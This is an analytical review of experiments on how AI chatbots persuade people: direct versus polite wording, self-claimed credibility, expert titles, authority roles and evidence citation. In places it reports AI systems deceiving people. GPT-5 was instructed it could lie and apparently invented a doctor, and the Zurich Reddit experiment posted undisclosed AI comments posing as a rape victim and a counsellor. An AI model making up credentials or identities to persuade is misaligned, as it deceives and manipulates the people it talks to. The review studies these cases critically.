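People get annoyed when machines tell them what to do. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) had 158 people imagine themselves in situations such as planning a fast-food meal despite a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Participants told a chatbot their plan, and a language model wrote the reply in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what they should and should not do. The polite one suggested an alternative. The third gave a blunt opinion as if by accident, with an "um" or an "I mean", and then softened it. Each person took part in two scenarios.

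| | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers showing no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers showing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The comparison between direct and polite replies fits reactance. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct." Someone who merely discounted the chatbot wouldn't think it was correct. Others suspected that it had an agenda, which is closer to persuasion knowledge. The threat scale can't separate these reactions because it measures both whether people felt the message tried to manipulate them and whether they felt it threatened their freedom to choose.

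Reactance doesn't explain everything. The chatbot that let its opinion slip provoked about as much anger and sense of threat as the direct one, yet people found it more persuasive. Some described it as funny, or like a sarcastic friend. The polite chatbot's advantage may also come partly from its content, since its example replies mention benefits such as better health or lower emissions, while the direct examples just give orders. Even the direct chatbot made people only mildly angry on average, and they were reacting to imagined plans rather than their own.

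Cox and colleagues didn't test the same orders from a human adviser, so their experiment can't show whether people resent them more from a machine. One participant objected to having "a technological parent", but several also called the polite chatbot condescending or patronising, much as they might a person. Experiments with robots have had mixed results on whether a more human-like presence helps. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghazali and colleagues in which commanding advice about diet provoked more reactance as text than from a robot with non-verbal cues. They also cite work on sustainability by Roubroeks and colleagues, in which machines with more social presence provoked more reactance, particularly when they used controlling language. A robot's rank may matter too, since a 2021 experiment found that one presented as an authority persuaded people less than one presented as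 a peer.

Sounding authoritative differs from giving orders and may have the opposite effect. Metzger and colleagues, whose study Cox and colleagues also cite, found that people trusted chatbots more when the chatbots used a highly authoritative style. A chatbot can state crash figures with complete confidence and still let the resident decide what to make of them.

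## Do people move less when an AI talks up its own credibility?

Moore and colleagues found a link between credibility talk and weaker persuasion, but it only just reaches statistical significance, both in their own conversations and in the older debates. The details of the two experiments also allow several other explanations.

### Four messages from GPT-5

Moore and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the cohort they used for this analysis, 32 people each had a text conversation with GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, about a proposition such as "Students should have to wear school uniforms." GPT-5 sent four short messages in each conversation.

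GPT-5 had wide freedom to make credibility claims. Its instructions were to build rapport, win the participant's trust and "persuade as if your life depends on it", and it was allowed to lie. The paper quotes a remark about an emergency-room doctor as an example of ethos. If GPT-5 wrote that remark, it made the doctor up.

A second model, GPT-5.1, scored the messages for reasoning (logos) and emotional appeals (pathos) as well as ethos. Phrases like "As a doctor..." or "I have no stake in this..." counted as ethos. Moore and colleagues put each conversation's average scores into a linear regression:

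change = β₀ + β_L × logos + β_P × pathos + β_E × ethos + β_B × baseline + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| change | How far the person's belief moved in the AI's direction |
| β₀ | The expected change in a conversation that is average in every other respect |
| logos, pathos, ethos | The conversation's average scores, in standard deviations above or below the mean |
| baseline | The person's belief before the conversation, also in standard deviations |
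| β_L, β_P, β_E, β_B | The difference in change that goes with one standard deviation more of each, holding the others fixed |
| ε | Everything the other terms leave out, such as mood, stubbornness and careless clicking |

The coefficient for ethos, meaning the AI's talk about its own credibility, was −0.097 (p = 0.048). The paper mostly gives beliefs as fractions of the scale, so this almost certainly means people moved 9.7 points less for each standard deviation increase in such talk. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 19 points.

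The baseline term, a straight-line adjustment for starting belief, can't properly account for how much room people had to move, or for regression to the mean. GPT-5 always argued towards the other side of the scale, so someone starting at 10 and someone starting at 90 both had 90 points of room to move in the direction it argued, but the adjustment treats them as opposites.

### The older debates

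Moore and colleagues ran a similar analysis on DebateGPT, a public dataset from the experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, 900 Americans took part in 600 ten-minute debates, each against either another participant or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation. The researchers assigned topics and sides at random. Debaters made an opening case, replied to the other side and concluded. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

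The analysis uses 750 of the 900 people because it leaves out those who received facts about a human opponent. Of these, 450 debated a human and 300 debated GPT-4.

A five-point scale needs a different kind of regression. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the same experiment, explain that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". An ordinal model assumes that people have a continuous underlying opinion and that the five answers cut it into ranges. Moore and colleagues used the form

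log [P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θ_k − (β_pre × pre + β_L × logos + β_P × pathos + β_E × ethos + γ + α)

Here Y is the person's answer after the debate, "pre" is their answer before it, k is a point on the scale, and θ_k is the cut-off between k and the next answer up. γ and α allow for average differences between experimental conditions and between topics. Because of the minus sign, a negative β_E means that more credibility talk goes with less agreement with the opponent.

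| | New conversations | DebateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 32 | 750 |
| Who was persuading | GPT-5 | A human (450) or GPT-4 (300) |
| Ethos coefficient | −0.097 | −0.161 |
| p-value | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| What one standard deviation more ethos goes with | About 9.7 points less movement | About 15% lower odds of giving a higher answer |

The two coefficients are in different units, so the second isn't necessarily a larger effect just because the number is larger. A 15% cut in the odds would lower someone's chance of answering 4 or 5 from 50% to 46%, which is a small change. Each coefficient also depends on how much ethos varied in its dataset. One standard deviation could be a single boast in GPT-5's brief messages but a whole paragraph about a human debater's career, so only the direction of the two results can be compared.

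Even the direction of the effect may have different causes in the two studies. The DebateGPT participants argued a side themselves, and in most conditions they ended up further from their opponent's position than they began. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people partly persuaded themselves by making their own case first. An opponent's boasting might have made them defend their side harder, but Moore and colleagues' participants had no assigned side to defend.

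### Could it be chance?

Moore and colleagues tested three kinds of rhetoric. If none of them mattered, three independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by three, to about 0.017, and neither ethos result is significant at that level.

That is a bit strict for a finding that appeared twice. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling p-values from independent datasets, gives about 0.011 for the pair, which would pass. But pooling only these two results ignores a third cohort in the same paper, with 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid. Moore and colleagues divided these participants into those who barely moved and those who moved a lot, then checked which kinds of rhetoric were associated with moving a lot. Emotional appeals were (p = 0.043), but ethos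 showed no significant association. Sorting people into two groups throws away information, so this is a weaker test than a regression on the full change in belief, but the cohort had more than twice as many people as the one behind the headline result.

The 32 conversations also don't show that credibility talk is worse than reasoning. The coefficient for logos was −0.091, almost the same as for ethos, but less precise (p = 0.112). One result can be significant and another not without any real difference between them. In Salvi and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4 with personal information clearly beat human debaters and GPT-4 without it did not. They originally reported a significant difference between the two versions, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error, and the direct comparison now gives p = 0.07.

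The size of the effect in the small cohort is also suspicious. With that much noise, a coefficient had to reach about 9.6 points to be significant, so if the true effect were 3 points, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it at least threefold. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), entire conversations with AI persuaders moved people about 13.9 points more than a neutral chat did. It would be surprising if a modest increase in boasting undid most of that effect.

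### Could the resistance come first?

Stubborn listeners, like the resident who asks what a computer would know, may prompt more credibility claims, which could distort the result. In the 84 conversations, about half of the participants moved roughly 4 points on average and the rest roughly 44. Suppose GPT-5 claimed credibility with 60% of the people who were never going to move much and 40% of the others, and the claims had no effect. The people who heard a claim would then move 20 points on average, and those who didn't would move 28. In the regression, that 8-point gap would appear as a coefficient of about −0.04, roughly two-fifths of the −0.097 that Moore and colleagues found.

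Researchers could test this with existing data and fairly little work. Moore and colleagues recorded belief after every message, so they could check whether GPT-5 used more ethos straight after a message that had failed to move someone. Their regression averages the messages together, so it loses their order. In DebateGPT, researchers could score only the opening statements, which debaters made before replying to each other, because a credibility claim there can hardly be a response to resistance.

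The lack of an association in the 84 conversations also counts against this explanation. If resistance strongly encouraged credibility talk, or if credibility talk put people off, the people who barely moved should have heard more of it. Either effect could still exist but be too small to detect in that sample.

### Whose credibility, and what counts as claiming it?

It is unclear whom Moore and colleagues' participants thought they were talking to. According to the paper's ethics statement, they learned only afterwards that it was a language model, and the on-screen instructions describe a conversation with "another participant". But according to the appendix, participants knew they would be talking to an AI. If they believed they were chatting with a person, the result is about how people respond to boastful strangers. If they knew it was an AI, a remark about what a doctor had told it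 would have sounded odd or plainly false. Either way, they were not reacting to an AI that described its own abilities accurately.

DebateGPT doesn't solve this, because most of the opponents were human. Salvi and colleagues found that human debaters told more stories and made more appeals to trust and similarity, while GPT-4 relied on logic and facts. The regression controls for experimental condition, which removes the average difference between human and AI opponents, but it still estimates a single ethos coefficient for both. If most of the "as a teacher" remarks came from people, that coefficient mainly describes how people respond to such remarks from other people. Estimating it separately for the 300 GPT-4 debates would help, but the smaller sample might well make the result inconclusive.

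The ethos scores are another weak point. Moore and colleagues tried to exclude citations of other experts, but their doctor example shows how easily one could be counted. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) counts any reference to authoritative sources as ethos. If Moore and colleagues' scores include some citations, those citations could hide part of the harm from self-praise, since there is evidence that citing experts can help.

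The other paper also used GPT-5.1 to label rhetoric, but compared its labels with those of human annotators and a second model. Moore and colleagues describe no such check, though one would be useful. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that researchers who analyse a language model's labels run about a one-in-three risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, even with the best models it tested. Careful prompting and accurate labelling did not remove the risk. Those models are older than GPT-5.1, but rescoring the 32 conversations with a few other models and differently worded instructions would show whether the result, which has a p-value of 0.048, stays statistically significant.

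Moore and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe their behavioural findings as provisional, note that the rhetoric analysis covers a small annotated subset, and call for larger studies. But in one heading they claim that people show "differential susceptibility to rhetorical dimensions", which the regression doesn't test. It estimates one average association for everybody, and would need extra terms to show that some people respond to credibility claims differently from others.

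### An experiment that would settle it

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar correlation, in which AI and human persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive. To test it, they randomly assigned some people to an AI limited to human-length messages at human speed. The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Because the limit also changed message length and speed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, but it is much better evidence than a correlation.

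In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested disclosures on a persuasive chatbot with 1,500 British adults and 60 policy issues. Their study is a good template for the credibility experiment, which could use the same kind of chatbot and randomly assign people to four groups.

| Group | What the chatbot does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat | Discusses something harmless, such as cats and dogs | Measures drift, so that a boomerang would show |
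| Evidence | Argues with evidence and adds a neutral sentence, such as "I can go into more detail on any of this" | Baseline for backfire |
| Evidence plus claim | Gives the same kind of evidence and adds "I have expert-level knowledge of this subject" | Isolates the claim |
| Claim instead of evidence | Makes the claim but leaves out one piece of evidence | Shows what happens when boasting uses up space |

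Software would add the sentences to the first and third replies regardless of what the participant had said, so that a participant's resistance could not trigger them. All participants would know from the start that they were talking to an AI, and the claim would have to be one the AI could honestly make. In all the persuasive groups, the chatbot's instructions would forbid any other remarks about its credibility.

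The added sentence has to be in the chatbot's context in case a participant asks about it, so later replies may differ between the groups. It would therefore be worth asking a random half of participants to state their belief after the first reply, while the evidence given to each group is still comparable. Comparing that half with the rest would also show whether the extra question changes people's final answers.

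The main outcome would be belief after the conversation, adjusted for belief before it. To avoid relying on a single noisy answer, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr averaged answers to three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, about whether people supported the policy, thought it was a bad idea and expected good consequences. Afterwards, participants would also rate how much they trusted the chatbot, how angry they felt, how much they had argued back in their heads and whether they had felt pressured.

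The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no disclosure, so a claim that cost 3 points would waste about a quarter of its influence. The number per group is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × SD² / effect²

In that study, final beliefs had a standard deviation of 27.1 points. If starting beliefs explain 45% of the variance, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed in planning, the remaining standard deviation is about 20 points. The two main comparisons are between each claim group and the evidence group, so a cautious significance threshold is 0.025 for each, which gives a z₁ of 2.24. A 90% chance of detecting a real effect gives a z₂ of 1.28. The required sample is then 2 × 12.4 × 400 / 9, or about 1,100 people per group.

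| Smallest backfire to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 620 |
| 3 points | 1,100 |
| 2 points | 2,480 |

The study would have 3,800 participants, with 1,100 in each of the three persuasive groups and 500 in the unrelated chat. Paying them $2.50 per text conversation, as Moore and colleagues did, would cost $9,500 before platform fees. Hackenburg and colleagues have run almost 19,000 conversations, so this scale is realistic.

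If only the group that lost a piece of evidence moved less than the evidence group, the missing evidence would be the cause, and an AI with unlimited space could talk up its credibility without becoming much less persuasive. If the claim truly made no difference, this sample would have about a 94% chance of ruling out an effect larger than 3 points in either direction, and the correlations in the two datasets would need another explanation.

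## Does it help to give an AI an expert's title or a position of authority?

Researchers have run randomised experiments that put an AI in charge or gave it a professional title. The clearest sign of harm comes from a small experiment with a robot. Experiments with titles have mostly found small gains or no difference.

### A robot in charge

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, had 32 people do difficult attention and memory tasks with Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes one task, in which participants listened to a string of directions such as "up, down, left, right" and then worked out where on a grid they had ended up. They gave a first answer, Pepper made a suggestion, and they gave a final answer. The researchers measured how much Pepper's suggestions changed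 people's answers.

Half of the participants met Saunderson, who ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. The others knocked on a door and found Pepper alone in the room, welcoming them to its study. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Pepper, as a helper, succeeded about 60% of the time with both men and women. When Pepper was in charge, the rate fell to about 45% with women and 25% with men.

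Saunderson and Nejat call the authority that comes with a role "formal" and the power to reward or punish "real". To vary real authority, they had everyone do the tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with it deducting money for wrong ones. Pepper was more persuasive when it offered rewards. The researchers relate this to prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks to avoid a loss. On this reading, participants saw Pepper's suggestion as less risky than their own estimate. But University of Toronto Engineering says the reward round came first. If everyone did the rounds in that order, participants may have become better at the tasks, or less impressed with Pepper, by the second round.

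The researchers had expected the robot in charge to be more persuasive, as human authorities usually are. Saunderson thinks the opposite happened mainly because people didn't accept Pepper as a legitimate authority. He argues that legitimacy requires a sense of shared identity and enough trust to believe the leader can achieve a common goal, and most participants were probably meeting a social robot for the first time. People may also have found Pepper domineering and felt their autonomy was under threat, a response known as reactance. He suggests this might explain the sex difference, since earlier research found men more defiant towards authority, but he calls the idea speculative. With 16 people in each group, the comparison involves perhaps eight men and eight women.

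The design also allows explanations other than resentment. In the helper sessions, Saunderson would ask, "Pepper, what do you think?" Participants saw a human scientist treat the robot's opinion as worth hearing. People in the other group, where Pepper ran the study, saw no such endorsement, and they may have wondered whether its hints were part of the test. Running a study also doesn't make a robot better at remembering directions, so the role gave Pepper power over participants without giving them a reason to think it was right.

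Other robots in charge have had more success. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which robot experimenters kept people labelling data long after they had started complaining, and robot coaches kept people practising after they wanted to stop. But these experiments measured whether people obeyed the robot, which they can do without believing what it says.

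Chang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 942 people watched videos of the robot Pepper. In some videos, Pepper behaved as if it had unusual abilities, such as sensing what people were doing without looking at them. They found that this made people comply with more of its requests, even though they rated its authority lower. Compliance with a robot's requests is therefore poor evidence that people accept its authority, and even weaker evidence that they accept its opinions.

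### An AI trained on medical data

A title tells the audience that a speaker knows something. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) gave 199 British adults short arguments about health, finance and politics. GPT-4 wrote all of them, but the participants read that they came from an AI, an AI trained on data from the relevant field, an average UK citizen or a human professional, such as a doctor. The subjects were imaginary, so nobody had an opinion about them beforehand. The health argument, for example, recommended a stomach drug called Celunova.

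Participants read a conversation in which a woman called Diane advises Robert to take the drug and shows him the argument. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to take the drug, but didn't say whether the argument had persuaded them. The table gives the average ratings.

| Topic | AI | AI trained in the field | Average citizen | Human professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 55.8 | 57.3 | 71.2 | 76.8 |
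| Finance | 49.8 | 55.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| Politics | 54.6 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 73.2 |

Ratings were higher with the expert label in every row, by an average of 4.6 points for the AI and 6.3 for the human. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule them out. With about 50 people per label and a standard deviation of roughly 23 points, a gain had to be at least about 13 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So the results don't show that expert titles are useless for an AI, and they give no sign of a backfire.

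Being labeled human mattered more than being labeled an expert. The human labels scored about 14 points higher on average than the corresponding AI labels, and the specialist AI scored below the average citizen on all three topics, although that gap was statistically significant only for health. So a title may help an AI a little but still leave it well behind a person with no qualifications.

However, these are guesses about Robert, and people may think others are more suspicious of AI than they are themselves. Robert might also take the drug simply because Diane recommended it. Teigen and colleagues suggest this as one reason why even the human professionals gained so little from their titles, although people in a pilot study had rated the expert sources as clearly more reliable. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues have since tested messages labelled as the work of an "expert AI model", but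 they didn't include a plain AI label for comparison, so the effect of the word "expert" can't be isolated.

### The same chatbot as a human expert

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) measured participants' own beliefs. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief most experts would reject, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief with facts and evidence over two rounds of conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told they were talking to either an AI or an "expert".

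Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. Making GPT-4o write more like a person didn't matter either. Boissin and colleagues conclude that people were persuaded by the facts and evidence, and that a human expert who could present the same material as calmly would be equally persuasive.

They also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, of about 518,000 in favour of a model without the label and the writing style. The larger model contained six extra terms, for the label, the style and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. Spread evenly over those six terms, the evidence is about nine to one against each. That is decent support for the label making little difference, but much weaker than 518,000 to one.

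The "expert" label also suggested to many participants that the speaker was human. In their final comments, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, while 21% suspected an AI. If people liked the expertise but felt more defensive with a human, the two effects could have cancelled out. To separate them, an experiment would need to include an AI with an expert label and a human without one.

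The dropout rate was slightly higher in the expert group, at 47.5% against 42.7%. To check whether this could have hidden a difference, the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, and they still found no difference. They also cite a working paper by Goel and colleagues with the opposite result, in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive when attributed to a human expert. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the null result doesn't mean the source never matters.

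Labelling a chatbot as human seems to have made it more persuasive in a newer experiment on a more personal subject. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot that they believed to be either an AI or a human. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 with the human label. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and which one people got made no difference. None of the three had a medical qualification, so medical expertise doesn't explain the human label's advantage.

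Participants also saw the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom than the supposed human, although both followed the same instructions. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically explained part of the gap in persuasion, but the evidence that the perceived threat to freedom also contributed was inconclusive.

The size of the gap is less certain. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, roughly a third of that group, but excluded nobody from the AI group for similar doubts. The people who remained may have been more trusting. If the doubters had moved only as much as the AI group did, including them would have cut the gap from 5.9 points to about 4.

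### Chatbots that play doctor

Designers can also build an expert's title into a chatbot's character. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment*, showed 494 Black women in the United States an animated mock-up of a chatbot for booking breast cancer screening. Its scripted messages came either from a plain chatbot with no name or picture, or from a Black woman called Ebony, who was presented as a family doctor or as a breast cancer survivor.

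On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.71 for the doctor, 3.68 for the survivor and 3.53 for the plain version. The doctor's lead over the plain version was barely statistically significant, and an overall test of the five versions found no difference. The medical title can't explain much of that lead, since the survivor scored almost as high without one. Both characters also had a face and a name, and their manner was warmer than that of the plain chatbot, which one woman called "so cold". The women never used the chatbot, and most took part before the release of ChatGPT.

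Several women were uneasy that the survivor character, a chatbot, credited screening with saving its life. One objected, "She is just a chatbot," and suggested that a real survivor called Ebony could introduce herself and explain that she was using a chatbot to pass on her message. The doctor character was also fictional, and some laws now restrict chatbots that pose as clinicians, but the criticism of it that Langevin and colleagues report was mostly about the name "Dr. Ebony", which some women found stereotypical. People may read "doctor" as a description of what the chatbot is for, but it is much harder to read a claim to have survived cancer that way.

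### Sounding authoritative

An AI can also convey authority through its style, without a title. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom talk for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The authoritative version made statements, avoided questions and mostly used "we" instead of "I". The submissive version was apologetic and hesitant. Afterwards, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

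The chatbot's style made no significant difference to donations or to trust in it. People found the submissive version slightly more benevolent, by 0.21 points, a borderline significant difference. But many participants may not have noticed the style. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether the chatbot was authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter did when it was both submissive and optimistic, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds like confidence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to an AI that they recognise as authoritative.

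Confident wording is easier to vary. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on AI explanations, randomly assigned them hedged words such as "might" and "possibly", neutral words, or confident ones such as "definitely". It cites earlier research in which hedging lowered people's trust and confidence raised it, even when the answer was wrong. Confident wording may already help language models persuade people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human persuaders trying to influence people's quiz answers used hedging words about 40% more often than the models did. The paper warns that the models' certainty could backfire when the quiz-taker knows the answer is wrong, which would match the research on overconfident witnesses.

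Sounding sure of the facts differs from vouching for oneself. In an earlier robot experiment that Saunderson described to Popular Science, emotional appeals such as "I'll be happy if you do this" worked better than lines such as "I can count perfectly, so this is the answer." The second line is self-claimed authority, though Saunderson classed it as a rational strategy. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people more often followed a robot that used the language of expertise than one that just listed facts. These results are compatible because the first experiment compared a boast with an emotional appeal, while the second compared expert-sounding language with bare facts. Neither shows what happens when a robot adds a boast to an otherwise identical message.

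### Giving orders and giving information

"Authority" can mean the power to tell people what to do or the knowledge to advise them. A review of persuasive technology, *The Effects of Sensory Cues on Immersive Experiences*, distinguishes commands, which create a new obligation, from suggestions, which give people information and let them decide.

The town in the roundabout example could put its chatbot in charge of the public consultation, with the power to cut residents off. Reactance should mainly be a problem with this role, which gives the chatbot power over residents without showing that it understands junctions. The town could instead introduce the chatbot as "our senior traffic engineer" and let residents ask it questions, which would signal expertise without giving it power over them. According to the Bayesian argument, that title should help, provided residents believe the town gives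 such titles only to systems that deserve them.

The experiments fit this distinction loosely. Pepper was less persuasive in a position of command, while none of the titles clearly reduced persuasion. In Langevin and colleagues' experiment, blunt messages with commands also made women slightly less willing to use the chatbot (an average of 3.49 out of 5) than polite ones did (3.70). The doctor did best when she was polite. But the difference between blunt and polite messages was borderline, and the women didn't rate the blunt ones as any more direct.

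A bigger problem is that the evidence against putting an AI in charge comes mainly from an experiment with 32 people and a robot, which also removed the human who vouched for the robot. Another is that Ballot and colleagues' participants found an AI more threatening to their freedom than a human even though the AI had no power over them, so avoiding commands may not be enough to prevent reactance. An experiment could test the distinction between the two kinds of authority properly by comparing chatbots that are in charge, have a title, have both or have neither. *Power Distance and Psychological Safety in LLM Counseling* notes that there is still little causal evidence on which styles of AI advice leave people feeling in control of their decisions.

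### Invented identities on Reddit

The best-known case of AI systems claiming credentials they lacked was a field experiment on the website Reddit. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The comments were not labelled as AI-written. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they listed comments in which the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

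People on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the Zurich researchers reported that a basic version of their system earned deltas for about 17% of its comments. A version that tailored its arguments to personal details guessed from the poster's history earned them for 18%, and a version trained on the forum's past successes for 9%. Human commenters earned them for about 3%.

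We can't tell from these numbers whether the invented identities helped. The researchers randomised the three versions of the system, but not whether a comment claimed an identity. The AI could choose an identity to suit the discussion, so it was more likely to pose as a survivor or counsellor when replying to a post about sexual violence. People posting on that subject may be easier or harder to persuade than people posting on tax policy, so comparing comments with and without a claimed identity would mix up the effect of the claim with the effect of the topic. The human commenters can't serve as a control group either, because they chose which posts to answer and wrote different arguments.

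The identities also differed in kind, since a counsellor claims professional expertise and a victim claims experience that other people may feel unable to question. Readers judged both as statements by people, so even a clear benefit would be weak evidence about an AI that openly claimed to be an expert.

When forum members learned of the experiment, many were furious. The moderators complained to the university and called the experiment psychological manipulation. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer condemned the project as morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The researchers argued that the potential benefits justified the deception and said they had checked every comment before posting it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

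The anger can't be explained by the false identities alone, because people also objected to the lack of consent, the use of their posting histories and the hidden AI on a forum that banned it. The researchers didn't follow up with the people who had awarded deltas, who might have kept their new opinions even after learning that the counsellor or survivor who persuaded them had never existed.

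## Does citing experts and evidence work better than claiming expertise?

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether an AI is more persuasive when it cites experts and sources. Across two experiments, 2,193 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they believed, and in most of the groups an AI argued against it.

### Taking a conversation apart

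Participants described the theory and explained why they found it convincing. A language model condensed this into one statement, such as that the moon landings were staged, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who answered 50 or more. In the first experiment, GPT-4 then responded to each participant's reasons in three chat messages, and participants rated the statement again.

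In the standard version, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to versions with one feature changed. Leaving aside a version that tested disclosure, the results were:

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Information only | The AI's instructions were to inform people, with no mention of persuading them | 11.6 |
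| Short | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| General statement | The statement that people rated left out the evidence they had given | 13.3 |
| Early rating | People gave their first rating before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No evidence | The AI had to persuade without facts, counterarguments or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-evidence version clearly differed from the standard one. The comparisons could have missed smaller differences, because each could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect.

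The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and added a control group that chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 in the control group. Regression to the mean therefore explains little of the change, and most of the effect doesn't require a conversation.

The no-evidence version comes close to testing how much an AI's opinion persuades people by itself. Participants read the standard version's introduction, which described an "advanced AI" that was "neutral and non-judgmental". The AI's instructions required it to make clear that it believed the theory was false. If about 1.4 points of the fall was drift, as in the later control group, the AI's opinion, stories and sympathy together lowered belief about a quarter as much as the standard version did. But the instructions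 didn't ask the AI to claim expertise, so this isn't a test of self-claimed authority.

The AI was told not to use facts, sources or reasoning, but some of its replies still included reasoning. When one participant said that an ancient group secretly controls society, the AI replied that a few friends struggle to keep a secret, let alone a global group over centuries. The participant's belief fell from 75 to 50. Because the average includes replies like this, the AI's opinion alone may persuade people even less than the average suggests. And because the ban covered facts, sources and reasoning together, the experiment can't show which omission reduced persuasion most.

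### Which strategies went with larger changes

Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, from "none" to "high". Many strategies tended to appear together, so the researchers combined them into five groups using principal component analysis, which finds scores that rise and fall together. They then used a regression to relate the groups to belief change in 658 conversations from the standard, information-only, short and no-evidence versions. The regression was like the one by Moore and colleagues but allowed for average differences between the versions.

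| Strategy group | What it includes | Extra fall in belief per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Contrary evidence, other explanations, flaws in the person's logic | 4.85 | 2.29 to 7.25 |
| Sources | Credible sources, expert consensus, further reading | 3.24 | 1.39 to 5.20 |
| Rapport | Respect, shared values, attention to feelings | −0.11 | −2.19 to 1.86 |
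| Harms | The belief's effects on other people | −0.83 | −2.61 to 0.92 |
| Stories | Anecdotes and analogies | −1.09 | −2.85 to 0.78 |

Facts and sources both went with larger falls in belief, and the difference between their two coefficients could easily be chance.

However, the AI chose these strategies after reading what each participant had written, so they weren't randomised. Scoring only the first message avoids one problem with the ethos analysis by Moore and colleagues, because the AI had not yet met any resistance. But what the AI can cite depends on the conspiracy theory. It can cite plenty of records and independent experts on the moon landings, and belief that they were a hoax fell by about 21 points in the versions with evidence. Among 17 people with beliefs about MKUltra, a mind-control programme that the CIA really ran, belief didn't fall. Topics with good sources may simply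 be topics on which believers are easier to persuade, and the regression doesn't adjust for topic.

The regression also predicts too large a loss when the evidence is removed. The no-evidence version scored 2.28 standard deviations below the standard one on facts and 0.97 below on sources. Multiplying these gaps by the coefficients gives predicted losses of 11.1 and 3.1 points, and the other strategies bring the total to 16.0. The actual loss in these conversations was 8.1 points. Either the coefficients overstate the strategies' effects, or a straight line fitted mostly to messages full of facts doesn't hold for messages with almost none.

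### Sources come with facts attached

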